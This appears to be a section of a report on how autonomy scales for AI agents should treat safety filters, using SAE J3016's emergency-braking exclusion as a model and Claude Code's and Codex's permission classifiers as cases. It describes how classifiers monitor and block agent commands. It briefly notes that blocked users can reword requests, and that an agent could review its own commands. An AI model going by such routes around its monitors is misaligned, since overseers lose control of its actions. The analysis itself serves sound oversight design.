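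According to Anthropic's support site, a user whose request is blocked can reword it or send it to a less capable model. The user cannot override the block. An override would defeat the classifier's purpose, which is to protect other people from what a user might do with the answer. Auto mode, by contrast, mostly protects users from what their own agent might do.

### What happens to the person's job

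| Classifier | The person's job without it | The person's job with it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Approve or reject each risky command | Say clearly what the agent may do, and answer when auto mode asks |
| Auto-review in Codex | Approve or reject each step outside the sandbox | Answer when Codex stops and asks |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Ask questions and decide how to use the replies | The same |

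The two permission classifiers change the person's role in SAE's sense, because their designers no longer expect a person to check each command. In Anthropic's words, the classifier "reviews actions instead of you". Constitutional Classifiers do not change that role, because nobody expected users to screen Claude's replies for weapons information before reading them.

When a permission classifier allows a command, it makes a decision that a person would otherwise have made. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer took over all 720 decisions, including the 713 approvals. This change is easy to miss if only blocks are counted. A permission classifier blocks very few actions, which makes it look like AEB, but the driver is still doing all of the driving when AEB does nothing.

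People still give up a role when a classifier takes over their approvals, even if they approved 97% of requests and weren't really reviewing them. SAE distinguishes role from behaviour, and by that distinction a tester who approved a dangerous command without reading it still had the job of checking it. The testers' results are a good reason to give that job to something else.

When the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode, and the user goes back to checking the agent's actions. By contrast, the driver's assigned job stays the same if AEB fails, and users have no extra work if a Constitutional Classifier fails, although the public has less protection.

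Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for the many people who had been skipping all the approval prompts. For them, the classifier works more like an emergency brake, because it adds a check without taking over any of their work. Making auto mode the default also brought in people who had been approving commands by hand, and for them the same classifier can replace their own judgement.

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for the agent, whose sandbox is no larger than before, but it slightly understates the change for the user. Under manual approval, the user's approval was enough to run a command. With Auto-review on, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code's absolute rules work similarly, and a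 user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves if those rules block it.

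## How agent autonomy scales treat safety filters, and how they could

If a permission classifier takes over a person's approvals, an agent autonomy scale should show whether the agent has become more autonomous. A clause in J3016 settles this kind of question for AEB. None of the five published agent scales described below has a similar clause for safety filters, and their descriptions of checks and approvals imply different answers.

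### What the published scales say

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy by how far developers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role:

- L1, operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- L2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
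- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
- L5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues don't discuss automated filters, but their definitions partly determine how their scale treats them. They define a user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request. A permission classifier doesn't make the initial request, so its approvals don't count as user involvement. An agent therefore becomes more autonomous on their scale when a classifier replaces the person who approved its commands.

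However, the agent's level may not change. In OpenAI's Codex example, the automatic reviewer left a person very few requests to answer, but that person could be described as an "approver" with or without the reviewer.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose would be more sensitive to the change. An evaluator first runs the agent with no user, then adds more user involvement each round until the agent completes enough tasks. An agent that has to wait for approvals would fail the first round. The same agent with a permission classifier could pass and be rated L5, even though its user can still give it instructions, which an L5 user can't. A very strict filter could lower the rating by blocking so many actions that the agent needs help to pass.

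Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the driving levels directly in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their levels, from A.0 to A.5, describe how much an agent depends on its principal, the person or group directing it. At A.1 the agent can do a single automated task. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances.

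They don't carry over the word "sustained" or the exclusion that depends on it. Read literally, A.1 would include AEB, since emergency braking is a single automated task.

Their definition of autonomy also conflicts with their levels on safety filters. They define autonomy as acting without external direction or control, and note that this control could come from "another AI system or control mechanism". A safety filter fits that description, so replacing a person with a classifier would only exchange one external control for another, and the agent's autonomy might stay the same. But the levels mention only the principal, who would have less to do after the exchange, so the agent's autonomy would rise on that scale.

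*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which the European think tank Interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, is a proposal on legal liability modelled on British law on automated vehicles. Its five levels depend on the range of an agent's functions, on whether the user or the system decides when and how the agent acts, and on the tools and environments it can reach. Liability stays mainly with the user at the lower levels and moves towards the developer at Levels 4 and 5.

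Interface does discuss built-in checks, including limits on the domains an agent can interact with, approval of plans and sign-off for transactions. It suggests that these checks could determine whether a Level 4 agent is dangerous enough for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In that case, the checks change a level's legal consequences but not the level itself. But Interface also expects that developers might offer Level 3 or 4 agents with user approvals to avoid the stricter standard for Level 5, so approvals can affect the level too.

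Interface doesn't say what happens when a machine gives the approval. This is a serious gap in a liability scheme based on who is in control. A user whose classifier approved a harmful command took no part in that decision, but chose to rely on the classifier.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a proposal by its chief executive that makes filters part of the scale. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, deliberately echoes J3016 with six levels:

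| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives information or advice | Perform every action |
| 1 | Proposes and carries out actions | Approve each action |
| 2 | Carries out a plan | Approve the plan |
| 3 | Decides and acts within set boundaries | Set the boundaries and decide cases beyond them |
| 4 | Acts across a broad scope | Watch for problems and step in |
| 5 | Can set its own goals | Provide strategic oversight |

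For Level 3, Reavis suggests software that checks each proposed action against the boundaries, then permits it, blocks it or refers it to a person. This software is a safety filter, and Reavis argues that a level means little unless software enforces it. J3016 has no such requirement, since a feature can qualify as Level 2 without AEB. Reavis presents the scale as the start of a discussion and asks whether one system should have different levels for different actions.

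In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose two scales that they developed for use at ExxonMobil. One rates what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and the other rates what the company allows it to do, from A1 to A5. The capability level sets an upper limit on the allowed level, and the company chooses a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. The company judges the whole system, including the software around the AI model and the company's own procedures.

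At A3, an agent's actions must have a person's approval, be reversible or come with "mitigation mechanisms". At A4, people set goals and guardrails beforehand instead of approving individual actions. A safety filter could be a mitigation mechanism at A3 or a guardrail at A4, but Zheng and colleagues don't say which.

Zheng and colleagues describe two deployments in which the company gave an agent less autonomy than it could handle. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, where a person approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company only lets it give advice (A2), even though software checks its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues expect that some narrow, reversible tasks could move up to A3 as those checks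 improve, so better filters can justify giving the agent more autonomy.

### J3016's two claims

SAE International excludes AEB on the grounds that it performs no sustained part of the driving task and leaves the driver's role unchanged. SAE's short summary of the levels, *automated driving*, presents the second claim as a consequence of the first, joining them with "and therefore".

That inference works in a car because the driver does all the driving that the system doesn't, so a device reduces the driver's share only when it takes over part of the driving on a sustained basis.

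The inference can fail for an AI agent because the agent does the task and a person may separately approve its actions, so a filter can take over work from either of them. A permission classifier can take over the approvals without writing any code. ReGuard, the filter that corrects a language model's steering in a simulator, could do much of the driving for a weak agent without changing the job of a person who was never steering.

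| System | Performs part of the task on a sustained basis? | Changes a person's role? |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | No | No |
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | Yes |
| Permission classifier that replaces manual approval | No | Yes |
| ReGuard used to steer for a weak agent | Yes | No |

The table's answer that a permission classifier isn't sustained fits SAE's terms, because a sustained system has to keep operating between events and the classifier does nothing until the agent proposes an action. One could still argue that an agent's task includes checking its commands, just as driving includes watching the road, and that the classifier therefore does part of the task all session.

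J3016's reasoning gives no good ground for ignoring a permission classifier that replaces a person, whether or not checking is part of the task. If it is, the classifier may meet neither of SAE's conditions for leaving a system out. If it isn't, the classifier still changes the person's role.

When the two claims lead to different levels, the person's role should decide the level. SAE's levels define which parts of the driving a person is responsible for, and sustained operation is a useful test in cars because it usually leads to the same level as the person's role does.

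### One coding agent, four treatments

Suppose a coding agent plans its own work and runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer can use it in three ways:

- Manual approval: the developer approves or rejects each command.
- Permission classifier: the classifier decides, and the developer takes over after repeated blocks, as in Claude Code's auto mode.
- No checks: every command runs.

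None of the scales' authors rates this example. Applying their definitions gives these levels:

| Scale | Manual approval | Permission classifier | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 to L4 | L4 or L5 | L4 or L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.3 or A.4 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Reavis | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A3 or A4 | A4 |

The range for Feng's scale under manual approval is wide because readers disagree about which level approvals belong to. Feng and colleagues call the L4 user an approver, but Zheng and colleagues summarise L1 as including approval before actions. The table leaves out Interface's scale because its levels also depend on the agent's range of functions and tool access, which the example doesn't specify.

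Reavis's scale is the only one that clearly separates the three cases, so it is the easiest to use for comparing ways of treating filters. There are at least four:

| Treatment | Rule | Manual approval | Permission classifier | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave filters out | Ignore the filter and rate what remains | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Count replaced human checks | Count a filter if a person would otherwise do its job | 1 | 3 | 4 |
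| Treat the filter as part of the agent | Rate the two together | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Use a separate scale | Ignore the filter in the level and describe it separately | 1 | 4, plus a description of the filter | 4, with no filter |

These levels describe how the agent is used, not the agent itself. When auto mode reaches its limit on blocked actions and returns to manual approval, the level drops from 3 to 1 under the two treatments that count the classifier. Reavis suggests a similar drop when a system detects something abnormal. If the agent runs overnight with nobody there to take over, Level 4 fits better than Level 3, even though the classifier is the same.

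### Leaving filters out

No published author states as a rule that agent levels should leave out safety filters, so the argument for it comes from J3016. SAE's exclusion prevents carmakers from reaching a higher level by adding emergency functions. Agent developers might instead want a lower level, because several of these proposals attach stricter duties to higher ones. If filters don't count, developers can't lower an agent's level by adding them. The level also stays the same when a developer updates the filter or the filter fails.

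*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) comes closest to this treatment in practice. An assessor chooses one of Feng's five levels and scores the agent on twelve kinds of risk. The result places the agent in one of three risk tiers, which determines the controls the framework recommends, such as limits on behaviour or closer monitoring. These controls do not directly affect the agent's autonomy level.

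The main objection to leaving filters out is that an agent with a good filter gets the same level as one with none. Liu and colleagues describe one type of coding assistant that runs workflows of more than 30 minutes and "may skip approvals". This description fits both auto mode and a session with no checks. Their autonomy score measures human supervision, so adding a classifier wouldn't improve it. Companies therefore have less reason to install filters, because they get no credit for them.

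A developer could also misapply the rule by replacing manual approval with a classifier and claiming that the agent is still at Level 1 because filters don't count. But ignoring the classifier leaves an agent whose commands nobody approves, which is Level 4. Adding AEB doesn't change a car's SAE level because the driver still does the whole job, whereas a developer who installs a permission classifier usually removes the person's check at the same time.

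### Counting filters that replace a person's check

Under this treatment, a filter affects the level only if a person would otherwise do its job. A permission classifier that replaces manual approvals counts, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers don't, because users never had the job of screening Claude's replies. No published author proposes this rule for filters, but it follows from SAE's claim about the driver's role and from Feng's definition of autonomy as operating without the user.

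The companies' own descriptions fit it too. Anthropic calls its classifier "a substitute for a human approver". OpenAI introduces Auto-review under the heading "Expanding autonomy at the sandbox boundary". Auto-review lets the agent cross that boundary without a person's approval, though the sandbox itself is no larger.

The best argument for this treatment is that it counts approvals as well as blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial by Claude Code's classifier. In the rest, the classifier blocked nothing but still changed the person's role.

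Deciding what a person "would otherwise" do is difficult. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had either used the mode without prompts or told the software to stop asking about a shell command. Suppose one developer has been approving every command and another has been letting every command run without approval, and both switch to auto mode. If their habits set the baseline, the classifier replaces a person only for the first, and the same software is at Level 3 for one developer and Level 4 for the other.

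SAE avoids this problem by basing roles on design rather than behaviour. A scale for agents could similarly set levels by who takes over the check when the classifier stops deciding. In Claude Code that is the user, because the software falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks. Both developers would therefore be at Level 3.

Under that solution, a rival product with the same agent and classifier but no manual mode would be at Level 4, unlike Claude Code, because its classifier does not replace a person. The difference is defensible, since only Claude Code would have a person to fall back on, but it would seem arbitrary to people who compared the two products while both classifiers were working.

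A higher level under this treatment also doesn't mean more danger. The example goes from Level 1 to Level 3 when the classifier replaces the developer, but in Anthropic's study the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. SAE's levels don't measure safety either, but readers who treat the level as a risk score would wrongly conclude that replacing the developer increased the danger.

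### Treating the filter as part of the agent

In J3016, SAE International treats crash avoidance as part of what a Level 3, 4 or 5 system does, because the system performs the whole driving task. It leaves AEB out only when a person is doing at least some of the driving. An agent scale that followed J3016 closely might therefore leave safety filters out when a person does much of the task and include them when the agent does all of it.

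Zheng and colleagues hold a version of this view, since they judge an agent together with the software and procedures around it. Reavis does too, and makes enforcement part of Level 3. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, builds the check into a design for company computer systems. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third issues the authorisation. A separate enforcement point verifies the authorisation before the action runs. Goujon presents this as a conceptual model and reports no trials.

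The argument for rating an agent and its safety filter together is that users get them as one product, and its behaviour depends on both. Ray's strict filter, for example, blocked most of an agent's calls, so a level that ignored the filter would not describe the product people were using.

However, this treatment can lower an agent's level without giving anyone more to do. Suppose a developer runs an agent with no checks, at Level 4, then adds a filter that confines the agent to one project folder and a list of approved websites, without ever asking a person. On Reavis's scale, the agent is now closer to Level 3 because it acts within set boundaries.

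J3016 doesn't have this problem because its levels depend only on how people and machines divide the driving. Uber's test system was Level 4 whether Volvo's emergency brake was on or off. The same rule works differently on a scale that also counts boundaries. If the scale counted a safety filter only when it replaced a human check, the confined agent would stay at Level 4.

A combined level also doesn't show whether the check is independent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier. Another developer could let the agent review its own commands, and the combined system might get the same level. Goujon's design keeps the layers separate, so that only the layer that decides on actions can widen what the system may do. A scale could require that kind of separation before counting a filter, but none of the five does.

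### Giving filters a scale of their own

BASt has a second scale for driving systems that intervene temporarily. None of the papers discussed here proposes a second scale for agents' safety filters. SAE International has a separate glossary that defines active safety systems but doesn't rank them.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) comes closest for agents. It describes an agent's authority as a set of separate settings, including its autonomy, permissions, limits and required approvals. For example, if a severe market disruption made the tests behind a trading agent unreliable, the control system could shrink the positions the agent may take, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to recommendations. Smaller positions would limit the agent without changing anyone's role, while an approval requirement would give a person a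 new job. Shajari has tested the system only in simulated trading.

Anthropic also puts task autonomy and security on separate axes in a chart of Claude Code's permission modes.

A second label for an agent, adapted from BASt's scheme, could state when a filter acts, what it does about a dangerous action and whose check it replaces. For auto mode, the label might read "checks commands before they run; blocks them and gives a reason; replaces the user's approval". A buyer could then distinguish auto mode from a session with no checks, even if both were at Level 4. A regulator could require a certain kind of filter at a given level without redefining the level.

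Ranking the filters would be harder. Shajari treats one set of permissions as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect:

- A ⪯ B means that B permits every request that A permits.
- If neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A is true, neither set is narrower.

A single scale of strictness can't rank every pair of safety filters. Suppose filter A allows an agent to delete files in the project folder but not to upload anything, and filter B allows uploads to approved websites but no deletions. Neither is stricter, because each permits something the other blocks. A company worried about leaks would prefer A, and one worried about losing data would prefer B.

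BASt avoids this problem by classifying interventions by kind rather than grading their quality. But a classifier that misses 5% of dangerous commands could then have the same label as one that misses 50%, so buyers would also need error rates from comparable tests.

BASt's grid would also have to change to describe permission classifiers. The grid covers only what a function does when it intervenes, which is enough for AEB because AEB doesn't change the driver's job the rest of the time. The grid would describe the few denials OpenAI's reviewer makes but omit its approvals. The label therefore has to include whose check the filter replaces.

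People might also ignore the second label. SAE cited the German framework in 2021 without adopting its levels for temporary interventions, and the US crash-reporting order uses only the driving levels. If buyers and regulators looked only at an agent's autonomy level, they would see Level 4 for both the guarded agent and the unguarded one, just as they would if the scale left filters out altogether.
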